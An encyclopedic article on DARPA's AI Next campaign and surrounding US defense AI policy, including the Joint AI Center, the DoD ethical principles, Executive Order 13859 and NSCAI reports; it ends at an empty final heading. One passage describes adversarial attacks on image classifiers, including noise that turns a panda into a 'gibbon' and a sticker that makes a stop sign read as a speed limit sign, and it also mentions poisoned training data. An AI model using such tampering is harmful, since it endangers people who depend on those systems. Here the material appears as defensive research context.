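# DARPA's AI Next campaign in US defense AI policy

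## DARPA and the launch of AI Next, 2017 to 2018

AI Next was an artificial intelligence (AI) research campaign by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA announced the campaign on 7 September 2018 and said it would spend more than $2 billion on it over several years. The money was for new and existing programs to develop machines that could reason in context, adapt to new situations and explain their results. In the same year, the Defense Department wrote its first AI strategy and set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to bring AI into use across the military. *AI Next Campaign*, DARPA's official page, now lists the campaign as complete.

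### How DARPA works

The Defense Department created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agency has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), it had a little over 200 government employees. Almost 100 of them were program managers, who oversaw roughly $3 billion a year and spent it mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories.

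DARPA's program managers come from universities or companies, usually for three to five years. They start research programs, choose the teams and can stop work that misses its milestones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) points out that the heads of the technical office and of the agency must agree. Even so, the managers have far more say than those at other federal agencies. For instance, they don't have to use peer review panels, as managers at the National Science Foundation do. About a quarter of DARPA's managers leave each year. The agency regards this as a strength because people come to get something done, while critics say it deprives DARPA of institutional memory and leads to duplicate work. DARPA's approach allows for failures, which have included research on telepathy for spying and a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through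 the jungles of Vietnam.

DARPA is separate from the Army, Navy and Air Force and their research organizations. Its director reports, through a deputy, to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The agency can therefore work on things that no military service has asked for, but it depends on others to use the results.

*DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), a set of slides by Peter Highnam, the agency's deputy director, gave DARPA's budget request for 2019 as $3.4 billion, a quarter of the Defense Department's science and technology money. Industry received 67 percent of DARPA's funds and universities 17 percent. Highnam told senators on 12 March 2019 that universities received a larger share of DARPA's AI research money, about a third in fiscal year 2018 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense*,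 2021).

### The three waves

DARPA divides the history of AI into three waves. John Launchbury, who directed the agency's Information Innovation Office, began using this scheme in 2015, according to *John Launchbury*, a page from Galois, the software company he founded. Technica Curiosa published a version for general readers, *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2017.

In the first wave, experts write down what they know as rules, and a computer works out the consequences. Launchbury's example is TurboTax, the American tax software. Lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to a person's income. Such systems reason well about a narrow subject, but they cannot learn, and they handle the natural world poorly. DARPA saw this in its 2004 desert race for driverless cars. The course was 150 miles long, and no car got further than eight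 miles because the vision systems had trouble telling a shadow from a rock. Five cars finished a year later, an improvement Launchbury credits to machine learning.

Machine learning is the second wave. Engineers feed a program many examples and adjust its calculations tens of thousands of times until its answers are close to correct. Face and voice recognition work this way. Launchbury called these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

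Launchbury's third wave, which was still mostly a hope, consisted of systems that would build models of how things in the world come about and then reason with them. A second-wave classifier labels a photograph "cat" because that label had the highest probability. An ideal third-wave system would also give reasons for the label, such as the animal's ears, paws and fur. It would also need far fewer examples. A second-wave program for reading handwriting needs 50,000 or 100,000 samples, whereas one with a model of how a hand moves across the page might need only one or two. Highnam's slides summarize the three waves as "describe," "recognize" and "explain."

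The boundaries between the waves are imprecise. The second wave begins in the 1990s in the slides, but Highnam testified that its theory dated to the mid-1970s and its practical success to the preceding 10 or 15 years. DARPA also defined the third wave by abilities that existing systems lacked, which is a more serious weakness because it left open how to build systems that had them.

When it announced AI Next, DARPA (2018) listed four faults of second-wave systems: they need a great deal of good training data, cannot adjust when conditions change, come with few guarantees about how well they will work, and cannot explain their results to users.

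Highnam brought two pictures to the March 2019 hearing to make the point about reliability. One showed a panda overlaid with a faint pattern of noise. Researchers had worked backwards from a highly trained classifier's own calculations to find a distortion that would change its answer. A person would still see a panda, but the classifier labeled it a gibbon (with 99 percent certainty, in Launchbury's earlier account). The other picture showed a stop sign with a small sticker on it, which a trained system took for a speed limit sign, a mistake that would keep a driverless car from stopping. An enemy could also cause such mistakes on purpose, and Highnam told the Senate Armed Services Committee panel that this "takes camouflage and deception to a whole new level". The pictures show that tampering can make image classifiers fail, but they don't indicate how often this would happen in the field.

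### China's plan and the new defense strategy

While DARPA was preparing the campaign, Washington was growing more worried about China. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets in stages. Michael Brown, who headed the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, described the first two stages to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Chinese AI was to match the international level by 2020, with a domestic market of 150 billion yuan ($22.3 billion), and achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, with a market of 400 billion yuan ($59.6 billion). Senators Joni Ernst and Jeanne Shaheen described the last stage, in which China would lead the field by 2030.

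The 2018 National Defense Strategy turned the Pentagon's planning toward competition with China and Russia. At the same hearing, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint AI Center, cited the strategy for the view that AI would change the character of warfare.

In July 2018, DARPA wrote in *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* that it aimed to outpace competing AI research around the world. Its September press release on AI Next, however, named no rival country and justified the campaign almost entirely by the technical faults of existing AI.

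### What DARPA announced

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, presented AI Next on 7 September 2018 at the close of the agency's 60th-anniversary symposium in National Harbor, Maryland. The press release put the sum at more than $2 billion, while Walker called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. The sum covered existing programs as well as new ones. Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year, or about 12 percent of DARPA's 2019 budget request.

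The campaign had three aims: to strengthen second-wave AI, to apply it aggressively to military problems, and to create the third wave. Walker gave priority to the third wave. Highnam put more weight on finishing the second, and told reporters in July 2019 that "we haven't completed the second wave of technologies", according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019), an article from a Pentagon information center. Walker said DARPA would build on private research but take on problems that were too risky for companies or not profitable enough in the short term.

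DARPA divided the work into five areas:

- New capabilities: the use of AI in other research, from analyzing cyberattacks and detecting fake images to recognizing targets and controlling artificial limbs. DARPA also wanted to automate slow office work in the Pentagon. Its goals included vetting a person for a security clearance in a week and accrediting a software system in a day.
- Robust AI: research, by analysis and by experiment, on how AI systems fail. DARPA considered this essential before the military could rely on AI in front-line units.
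- Adversarial AI: defenses against altered inputs, such as the stop sign, and also against corrupted training data and cyberattacks on the software itself.
- High-performance AI: more computing for less electricity, and learning from far fewer labeled examples. DARPA had already run AI algorithms on analog hardware with 1,000 times the speed and 1,000 times the power efficiency of the best digital processors.
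- Next-generation AI: algorithms that can explain their actions and reason with common sense.

Only one of the campaign's areas, next-generation AI, belongs entirely to the third wave, although the third wave dominated the publicity. Most of the other areas fix problems in second-wave AI or apply it. Some of the research began before the campaign, such as Lifelong Learning Machines, a 2017 program on systems that keep learning in use without losing what they learned before.

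Sources give different counts of the programs in AI Next. The press release listed more than 20 programs that advanced AI itself and more than 60 that applied it. Walker's figure from the same day, 80 of DARPA's 250 programs, appears to be the sum of the two. In November, DARPA (2018) put the number of programs using AI at over 50, and Highnam's written testimony in March 2019 gave more than 24 programs advancing AI and more than 55 using it. DARPA's *AI Next*, a later summary page, gives "some 50 new and existing programs" for the campaign. The higher totals cover all DARPA programs involving AI, whereas the summary page's figure covers only the campaign's own portfolio. But Walker had said that the plan would include all of the agency's AI investments, so the campaign probably never had clear boundaries.

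### Machine Common Sense

Machine Common Sense best illustrates what DARPA meant by third-wave research. DSIAC's *Can Common Sense Be Built into AI?* (2018) identifies the program as part of AI Next. Its manager, David Gunning, gave everyday examples of common sense in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018). Anyone can tell whether an elephant fits through a doorway, and nobody who hears "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" thinks the canyon flew. People rarely state such knowledge because it is obvious, which makes it hard to write down for a machine.

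Many earlier projects had tried to give machines common sense. Cyc, a 35-year effort to put common sense into formal logic, covers many topics, but its rigid symbols never quite match what people mean. The Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that had been extracting facts from the Web continuously since 2010, had 120 million entries by 2018, but they were too shallow for much more than looking up answers. Gunning thought the time was right for another attempt because machine learning could now predict what happens next in a video, and psychologists had mapped in some detail what infants know and at what age.

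DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), came out on 19 October and described two approaches. In one, teams would build models that learn about objects, places and agents (anything that acts toward a goal) from experience, as a small child does. Psychologists test babies by showing them unexpected events, such as one solid object passing through another, and recording their surprise. DARPA planned to show the models similar videos and have them output a measurable surprise signal. The tests had three levels: predicting what comes next, learning the properties of something new, and solving a problem. DARPA expected the models to have the abilities of an 18-month-old by the end of the program.

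In the other approach, teams would build a store of general knowledge from the Web, a job that DARPA compared to a research librarian's. The store was meant to match what an average American adult knew in 2018, and DARPA would measure it with five sets of questions from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018) included a sample question: A student gives two identical plants the same soil and water, then puts one near a window and the other in a dark room. Will the plant near the window produce more oxygen, carbon dioxide or water? The institute kept the final test questions hidden and limited the number of attempts so that teams could not tune their systems to them. Only one of the five sets was ready when DARPA issued the call.

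DARPA planned for four years of work from June 2019, with tests every six months and the following targets. For the child-like models, the percentages are the share of infant milestones at which a model matches human performance.

| Year | Child-like models: prediction | Child-like models: learning from experience | Child-like models: problem solving | Web-based systems: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
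| 1 | 30% | – | – | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | – | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

A team would not lose its funding just for missing a target. The initial target for the Web-based systems was also low, since random guessing gets a third of three-option questions right. A high score would be harder to interpret, because DARPA let teams use machine learning, hand-coding, crowdsourcing or any mixture. A purely statistical system that reached 80 percent would have met the target of a third-wave program with second-wave methods, although MIT Technology Review thought that feeding a machine lots of earlier questions would not work reliably.

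### AI Exploration

DARPA used AI Exploration to fund ideas that were too undeveloped for a program of that size. It launched AI Exploration on 20 July 2018, seven weeks before AI Next, and then made it a key part of the campaign. The agency posts a topic, gives researchers about a month to submit proposals, and makes awards within 90 days of the posting. Highnam told the Senate Armed Services Committee that DARPA's usual process took six to nine months from proposal to contract.

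DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) capped each award at $1 million, including any share of the cost that the researchers bore themselves. A team first spent three to nine months on a feasibility study. If the results were good and money was available, DARPA could fund a proof of concept lasting another nine to 15 months, with the whole project limited to about 18 months. DARPA paid fixed amounts as the team reached its milestones, under a type of agreement exempt from the government's procurement regulations.

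DARPA's research calls covered a wide range of topics. On 28 September 2018 DARPA (2018) asked for AI that could serve as a trusted collaborator in scientific discovery. In another call, *Microscale Bio-mimetic Robust Artificial Intelligence Networks (µBRAIN)*, it sought ways to make computing smaller and more energy-efficient by studying very small flying insects.

By March 2019 DARPA had posted six topics and committed about $45 million, a little over 2 percent of the sum announced for AI Next. Awards were capped at $1 million each, which implies at least 45 awards in eight months. Highnam described all this work as unclassified, fundamental research. Scientists normally publish such research where anyone, including people in China, can read it, although the program's rules allowed DARPA to require them to get its permission before publishing.

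## The Pentagon's strategy, AI center and ethical principles, 2018 to 2020

### The defense AI strategy

The Department of Defense wrote its 2018 AI strategy as a classified annex to the National Defense Strategy and published an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019. The main aim was to adopt AI quickly. The Department planned to find suitable uses, test them and expand the ones that worked, because it feared that it would otherwise be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Most of the uses in the summary, such as analyzing images, predicting when aircraft parts would fail and automating repetitive office work, needed only existing AI.

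DARPA's research had a small place in this plan, which mentions AI Next only once, in a box on DARPA at the end of the section on military ethics and AI safety. The box uses explainable AI as its example and describes it as one component of a campaign to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving", but does not mention a budget or assign the campaign a task.

The placement suggests that the Department saw AI Next partly as a source of AI that people could trust, and the wording supports this. On the preceding page, the Department promised to keep funding explainable AI so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Highnam described the aim of DARPA's Explainable AI program in almost the same words to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2019. But he gave a more practical than ethical reason for the program, which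 was that military sensors and networks produce data faster than people can absorb it.

Each of the summary's four main parts has a box about a program or organization, and DARPA may simply have been given the last one. The box also does not prove that the strategy led to AI Next. The Department delivered the full strategy to Congress in June 2018, according to National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018), more than two months before DARPA announced the campaign.

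### The Joint AI Center and DARPA

Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of the Joint AI Center on 27 June 2018. According to the National Law Review, his memo gave the center four tasks. It was to run large projects on urgent problems that the military services shared, build a common stock of data, tools and expertise, work with partners inside and outside the government, and help write standards for developing AI. The center reported to Dana Deasy, the Department's chief information officer. Its director, General Jack Shanahan, had previously led Project Maven, a program that used commercial AI to analyze surveillance video.

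In section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, passed that summer, Congress required the Department to coordinate its work on developing AI and moving it into military use. The senior official in charge of that coordination also had to study the Department's position in AI. General Shanahan told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his staff had used the section's language to frame the center's roles, although the section did not create the center.

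The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that included software executives, had recommended a center that would advance applied AI research and coordinate research across the Department, according to the RAND Corporation study *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019). The Department instead gave the Joint AI Center the job of delivering usable AI in the near term. Long-term research stayed with DARPA and the other organizations overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering.

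Deasy explained this division to a House subcommittee in December 2018, in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*. The research side would tell the center about new technologies, and the center would send back data and users' comments from the field. The Defense Innovation Unit worked between the two, testing commercial products in two years or less. General Shanahan described the range as "from AI now to AI next".

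One of the strategy's goals was for the center to dissolve "the traditional sharp division between research and operations", but the Department of Defense had put research and delivery under different senior officials. Cooperation would depend on those officials' goodwill, or on the secretary or deputy secretary stepping in.

The budget shows that research still mattered. General Shanahan gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a breakdown of the $927 million that the Department requested for its three major AI programs in fiscal year 2020:

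| Recipient | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $409 million | 44% |
| Joint AI Center | $268 million | 29% |
| Project Maven | $250 million | 27% |

DARPA's share was close to the $400 million a year that AI Next's announced total implies. It was the largest of the three shares, although the two delivery programs together would receive more. The figures exclude Army, Navy and Air Force spending on AI, and the Department classified its overall total as secret.

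### From a DARPA program to military use

At the March 2019 hearing, Highnam described how DARPA tries to get its research into use. Before a program starts, its manager talks to people throughout the military to work out who would benefit if it succeeded. DARPA also seeks an agreement that a future user, in one of the services or an intelligence agency, will take up the result. The Joint AI Center would then help with engineering, deployment and long-term upkeep, starting at the prototype stage, which Pentagon budgets call 6.4. Highnam said he was "really happy" to have a partner for this work.

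A technology could also reach the military through a company, without the center's help. Highnam said that DARPA often wanted industry to build proven research into commercial products that the Department could "buy back".

The Department announced a division of labor between DARPA and the center before it had identified any DARPA program to transfer. General Shanahan told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the two organizations were in early conversations about when a technology would be ready to hand over, and he added, "We don't have programs identified yet." He had been director for only two months and AI Next was six months old, so this is weak evidence against the plan.

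The Defense Innovation Unit was further along. It had launched a six-month trial of a commercial airline supplier's predictive maintenance software on the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft. The unit estimated from early results that the software could reduce unscheduled maintenance by 28 percent across six of the aircraft's subsystems. The unit and the center were already planning to extend the software to other aircraft and to ground vehicles.

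The center had good reasons to prefer commercial products. General Shanahan wanted early successes to persuade the services to cooperate, and a commercial product that already worked was a safer choice than a DARPA result that might need years of engineering. He said of Project Maven that "we went with commerciality every time".

Highnam wrote to the committee that DARPA had met with the Pentagon's finance and information systems agencies to see whether its AI could help with office work. He warned that the AI would have little to learn from until the Pentagon paid for software to connect its separate databases and record how staff dealt with unusual cases.

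The center had the same trouble with its first helicopter project, which was meant to predict maintenance needs for the H-60. The existing records were often incomplete, wrong or not detailed enough. AI Next was funding methods that would learn from fewer labeled examples, but those methods would still need accurate data.

### The center's limited powers

In March 2019 the center had 30 people, on loan from the services and other parts of the Department, and expected to have more than 50 within five months. General Shanahan said that in fiscal year 2018 the Department had 511 projects that were mainly about AI. That was about 17 for each member of his staff, who also had their own projects to run.

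The deputy secretary's memo told the services and agencies to coordinate any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year with the center. Deasy said this did not give the center control over the projects or their money. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether the coordination was happening, General Shanahan replied that it was "not fully in place yet".

The $15 million threshold left out small research projects, which could be very important. General Shanahan gave the example of a $200,000 university project that might provide the insight the Department needed on autonomous vehicles. He wanted the Pentagon's leaders to know about such work, but the rule would not bring it to their attention. Even large projects were hard to track because AI had no budget line of its own, so for fiscal year 2020 the Department had to ask each organization what it was spending.

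RAND examined these problems in the study that section 238 had called for. Tarraf and colleagues conducted 68 interviews in the federal government, 59 of them in the Defense Department, and 34 in industry and universities. They concluded that the center could list the Department's AI projects but could not redirect money or stop projects that didn't fit the strategy. The center also lacked a five-year plan and long-term funding commitments. People inside the Department disagreed about the center's purpose. Some wanted a center of expertise with few powers, while others imagined a full agency.

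RAND offered two remedies. The first was to give the center authority over the services' AI budgets and staff. This would probably require help from Congress, and RAND acknowledged that it went against a recent reform in which Congress had moved power over purchasing from the Pentagon's central offices back to the services. The second was to strengthen the AI organization within each service and bring their leaders together in a council under the center's director. With either remedy, the director would take problems to the deputy secretary's management group at least once a year.

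The center had commissioned the study and stood to gain from a finding that it needed more power. But the finding that it lacked control over money is solid, because Deasy had already told Congress so. Whether the center needed that control remained in dispute. General Shanahan told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2019, before RAND's government interviews began, that section 238 gave him the authority he needed to coordinate projects. He said he would ask the Department for more if that proved wrong. Deasy had said that the center would take on a greater role in other organizations' AI programs "over time, when properly resourced".

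These limits also affected AI Next, because the center could recommend a DARPA technology to the Army or Navy and offer some money and tools, but could not make either adopt it. RAND's interviewees worried about the "valley of death", the Pentagon's term for the gap in which promising research fails to become a product. Tarraf and colleagues also found that the Department's research organizations communicated mainly through personal contacts. They recommended regular reviews of all the Department's AI investments and a workshop where the people running AI projects could compare results.

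### The ethical principles

The Department's work on AI ethics began before AI Next. In 2018 Google decided not to seek further work on Project Maven, and the Department asked the Defense Innovation Board to help draft principles for military AI. The National Law Review reported that the Board discussed the task at a meeting on 11 July 2018. The Department later promised, in the summary of its strategy, to set out principles for the lawful and ethical use of AI after consulting experts from universities, companies and other countries.

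General Shanahan discussed both this work and AI Next in a written answer to Senator Mazie Hirono after the March 2019 hearing. She had asked whether the Department had separate efforts on the ethics of using AI and on the errors AI systems might make. He described the Board's project and Explainable AI, which he called a major component of AI Next. He said progress on explanation would help people use AI safely and ethically.

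The Board approved its proposal on 31 October 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles on 24 February 2020:

- Responsible: Defense personnel will use appropriate judgment and care, and will remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: The Department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: The relevant personnel will understand the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates. This includes methods and data sources that others can audit, and proper documentation.
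- Reliable: Each AI capability will have clearly defined uses, and the Department will test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: Engineers will design AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The Department will be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Esper kept the Board's five headings but changed some of the wording. The Board had wanted the Department to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, whereas the Department promised to "minimize" unintended bias in general. The Board had also made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the final version leaves out that word.

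DARPA announced AI Next 17 months before Esper adopted the principles, so it cannot have designed the campaign to carry them out. The campaign and the principles overlap because they deal with some of the same faults in AI.

### What research could contribute

The closest match is between AI Next's work on robust and adversarial AI and the principle that AI should be reliable. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program (misprinted as "short autonomy" in the hearing transcript) covered vehicles and other machines that keep learning. Highnam explained that machine learning can help an autonomous aircraft or ground vehicle cope with unexpected conditions, but makes it harder to be sure the vehicle will stay within safe limits. The program combined mathematical proofs, simulations and new design methods to provide that assurance.

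According to Tarraf and colleagues at RAND, testing methods in 2019 were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where a failure could kill people. Mathematical proofs rarely work for large systems, and simulations can miss important features of the real world. RAND wanted DARPA and the services' laboratories to develop the science of testing, and the Joint AI Center to turn it into guidelines. Besides research, making AI reliable would require someone to define what a system is for and stop people from using it for anything else.

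Explainable AI would help with only part of traceability. It could help an analyst decide whether to trust a particular result, but traceability also covers the origin of the data and the records that engineers keep, and RAND found serious gaps there. In one of RAND's illustrations, an Army database gives the number of tanks at a base without indicating whether that includes only working tanks, only tanks assigned to a unit or every tank on the site. Even if an AI system explained how it used that number, the user would still not know which tanks it included. The remedy is better record-keeping, which the Department can require without new science.

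Highnam told the Senate Armed Services Committee that people often build bias into a system unintentionally when they choose the training data, which might make the system recognize "Joe or Jane" more readily. He said DARPA had several programs on the problem, including a large one on understanding group biases, but gave no results. Such research can measure how often a system makes mistakes about different groups, but the Department would still have to decide how large a difference to accept and whether a system with a known bias is still better than the people it would assist.

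Governability depends on commanders' decisions as well as engineering. Assured Autonomy could help a machine detect that it was leaving safe limits, and engineers can build an off switch, but switching the machine off might not help. Some of RAND's industry interviewees suggested monitoring AI systems in use instead of proving in advance that they were safe. Tarraf and colleagues replied that monitoring works only if people notice a fault early enough, can tolerate its consequences and can manage without the system while it is offline. These conditions may not hold in combat. For example, switching off a missile defense system might be most dangerous just when it starts to malfunction, and a commander would have to weigh that danger against the risk of leaving it on.

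Of the ethical principles, responsibility depends least on research. A 2012 Department directive already covered part of it by requiring that the people in charge of autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. DARPA's work on explainable AI could give them better information for that judgment, but the Department still had to decide who would answer for a mistake. When Hirono asked General Shanahan who in the Department was responsible for the ethical use of AI, he named no single official. He said that developers, trainers, leaders and users would share the responsibility, and that the Joint AI Center would play a central role in policy.

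## The executive order, the National Security Commission and competition with China, 2019 to 2021

### Executive Order 13859

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019, five months after AI Next began and a day before the Defense Department released the summary of its AI strategy. The order made AI a national priority and launched the American AI Initiative, a policy meant to keep the United States ahead in AI research and use. A White House committee on AI would coordinate the initiative, and the committee's co-chairs would decide which agencies had to take part.

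Agencies that funded AI research had to treat it as a priority from fiscal year 2020 onward, as far as this suited their missions. They also had to report to the White House's budget and science offices twice a year. After the president sent his budget to Congress, they had to explain their plans for AI. Within 90 days of Congress approving their money, they had to list the programs involved and estimate their spending on each.

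The order gave agencies no new money and set no minimum for AI spending. Each agency was to budget an "appropriate" amount, and everything in the order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", which only Congress can provide.

The order also gave the president's national security adviser 120 days to organize a plan for protecting the American lead in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It did not name China or any other country, and it allowed the plan to be secret.

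Neither DARPA nor AI Next appears in the order. The Defense Department appears by name only in a list of six agencies that were to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers. The order probably changed little for DARPA, since AI Next was already under way. General Shanahan told the Senate Armed Services Committee a month later that the order was "a start" but needed an implementation plan.

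The reporting rules had an effect. In 2019 federal agencies adopted their first common method of counting AI research spending, according to *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president. Nondefense agencies requested $973 million for AI research for fiscal year 2020. DARPA alone requested more than two-fifths as much for AI that year.

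### DARPA's argument about China

Highnam made the case for DARPA's research at the March 2019 Senate hearing. His prepared statement did not name China, although it ended with a promise to push "critical frontiers ahead of our nation's adversaries". When Senator Shaheen asked how the United States would stop China from becoming the leader in AI by 2030, Brown and General Shanahan answered.

Highnam argued that research around the world focused on second-wave machine learning, which had many commercial uses. He said DARPA would make this kind of AI robust enough for defense and help create the third wave. It could draw on American universities, government laboratories and companies, a mix that he said no other country could replicate.

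Good evidence supports the claim that others were neglecting robustness. In November 2019 the Commission reported that only a very small share of AI research dealt with defending AI systems against deliberate attacks, and it counted a DARPA program among the few exceptions. Companies have less reason than armies to pay for this work, since nobody gets hurt when a photo app mislabels a picture.

The third wave was a forecast, and in 2019 DARPA could not show that machines would learn to reason in context, or when. Highnam's best evidence was the agency's record, and his example was driverless cars. DARPA had funded research on computer vision and autonomous control in the early 1980s, which laid the basis for its driverless vehicle races two decades later. Those races led to the technology that car companies were developing in 2019.

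This history shows that DARPA can start a field long before companies see a profit in it. But the research took more than 20 years to produce useful results, and much of the benefit went to commercial firms, whose products other countries can buy or imitate. China was aiming to lead in AI within 11 years. If third-wave research took as long as driverless cars, its results would come too late to affect that competition.

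Highnam's claim about the American research base was the hardest to defend. Brown told the same hearing that China was setting up research institutes in the United States, investing in American AI startups, recruiting people who worked there and forming partnerships with universities. The Commission reported in November 2019 that China and Russia had also founded institutes similar to DARPA for military AI.

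The Commission found that many American universities and technology companies depended on Chinese nationals for research and technical expertise. Shaheen told the witnesses that it was not in the country's interest to turn away foreign students or send them home after they graduated. Even if Highnam was right that no rival could build an equal system, China could benefit from the American one without copying it.

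### Evidence and forecasts about China

Brown's most alarming claim was that Chinese law required the immediate transfer of every commercial AI innovation to the military. He linked this to what he called civil-military fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. He gave the senators no source, and the claim is missing from his written statement, which has footnotes for most of what it says about China. The Commission was more cautious in November 2019. It described an intensifying effort that involved a growing number of companies and was eroding the line between civilian and military research, which is still a serious concern for the Pentagon but far short of an automatic transfer of every innovation.

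The written statement has firmer evidence of China's ambitions. The central government had funded a national AI laboratory, and local governments had pledged more than $7 billion for AI. But the Commission found large gaps in the data on what China actually spent. Some reports put the government's spending on AI research at tens of billions of dollars, while other analyses suggested a few billion in 2018.

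Brown also used a figure from the Congressional Research Service to show how much the Pentagon's position had changed. In the 1960s, he said, US defense accounted for a third of the world's research and development, and "now that number is 3.7 percent". His written statement dates the second figure to 2016 and gives the numbers behind it:

| | 1960 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world research and development | 69% | 28% |
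| Federal government's share of US research and development | 65% | 24% |
| Business's share of US research and development | 33% | 67% |
| US defense's share of world research and development | more than a third | 3.7% |

Defense's share of American research fell from about half to about 13 percent. These figures cover all fields of research, so they do not show who was ahead in AI. The share could also have fallen without the Pentagon spending less, if other countries and American companies spent much more.

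The decline does help explain DARPA's strategy. Venture capitalists put $9.3 billion into AI companies in 2018, almost 23 times DARPA's AI budget request for 2020. DARPA could not match that spending, so it made sense for the agency to look for problems that companies were neglecting.

The evidence on which country was ahead was mixed. Brown told Shaheen that China probably had more patents and more money going into startups, while the United States had advantages in education, AI hardware and long-term research. The Commission counted more than 2,000 American AI startups, twice as many as in any other country. It also cited a study predicting that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020, and in the top 1 percent by 2025. Citations measure influence among researchers, which may have little to do with military strength.

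The Commission also considered China's advantage in data overstated, although many people expected China to win because its government could collect so much. It cited June 2019 testimony by Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology at a hearing on China's pursuit of AI. Data is useful only for particular tasks, so records of Chinese consumers' purchases can help a company predict what they will buy next but won't help a navy recognize a submarine.

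Brown compared the contest with China to the Cold War technology race against the Soviet Union. The comparison fits the rivalry between the two governments, but it fits the technology less well. Brown pointed out that AI, unlike the Manhattan Project, had no single goal and would become part of everything. The United States and China also shared more researchers, investors and companies than the United States and the Soviet Union ever had. One country could therefore lead in some uses of AI and trail in others for decades, without either winning.

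### How much of the $2 billion was new

NSCAI put DARPA's AI request for fiscal year 2021 at $459 million, $50 million (12 percent) more than for 2020. Five years would cost about $2.05 billion at the 2020 rate of $409 million, or about $2.3 billion at the 2021 rate. Both totals fit DARPA's promise of "more than $2 billion" for AI Next.

The campaign's total was most likely just DARPA's normal AI budget added up over five years. The total included existing programs, and General Shanahan described DARPA's 2020 request as money for AI Next. Highnam wrote in his statement that the campaign was "simply a continuing part of its historic investment" in AI.

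The calculation depends on the number of years. DARPA said only "multi-year" in its announcement. The five-year term comes from Walker's speech, and the Commission repeated it in November 2019. The same rates would give $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion over four years, which is less than DARPA promised, and about $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion over six. The rates are based on budget requests, and Congress may have approved different amounts.

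The arithmetic also doesn't rule out that DARPA raised its AI spending shortly before 2020 and then included the increase in the campaign. Some of the work was certainly new, such as the 48 AI Exploration awards DARPA had made by the time Highnam answered the senators' written questions, but those awards were a tiny part of the total.

In March 2020 the Commission gave DARPA's annual request and added that the agency had also set aside $2 billion for research on "contextual AI", another name for the third wave. It did not make clear that the two figures overlapped, so a reader could easily count the same money twice. The description also left out the second-wave research that DARPA had included in the campaign.

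### The Commission's early reports

The Commission had 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. It first met on 11 March 2019, the day before Highnam testified, and General Shanahan was among those who spoke to it.

In November 2019 the Commission told Congress that AI Next, which it cited as an example of a large-scale research initiative, "points in the right direction." It also wanted far more federal money for AI research, including work on common sense and resistance to attack, which were already among DARPA's aims. But its main criticism was that the government was failing to turn American strengths in AI into military advantages. More research at DARPA would not shorten the delays in putting software to use. An application might take two weeks to build, but getting permission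 to share the data could then take more than six months, and getting permission to run the software on an existing network could take another six months to a year.

In March 2020 the Commission called the growth in the Pentagon's AI research budget "welcome and urgently needed", but thought it was probably too small to keep the United States ahead. The Commission made no specific request for defense research because it first wanted to examine the Pentagon's priorities. It asked Congress to double funding for non-defense AI research to $2 billion in fiscal year 2021.

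The Commission had a good reason to start with civilian research. In 2018 the National Science Foundation, the main source of federal money for computer science at universities, spent $165 million on core AI research and had to turn down another $185 million in well-rated proposals. DARPA relied on the same universities for ideas and future program managers, so it would also suffer if they declined.

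Computer chips became more prominent in the Commission's advice that year. In *Joint Written Testimony* to a House subcommittee in September, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) called China a "pacing competitor" with the resources and determination to use AI against American interests. They asked for a national chip strategy that would build on DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a research program on new kinds of electronics.

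### The final report and DARPA

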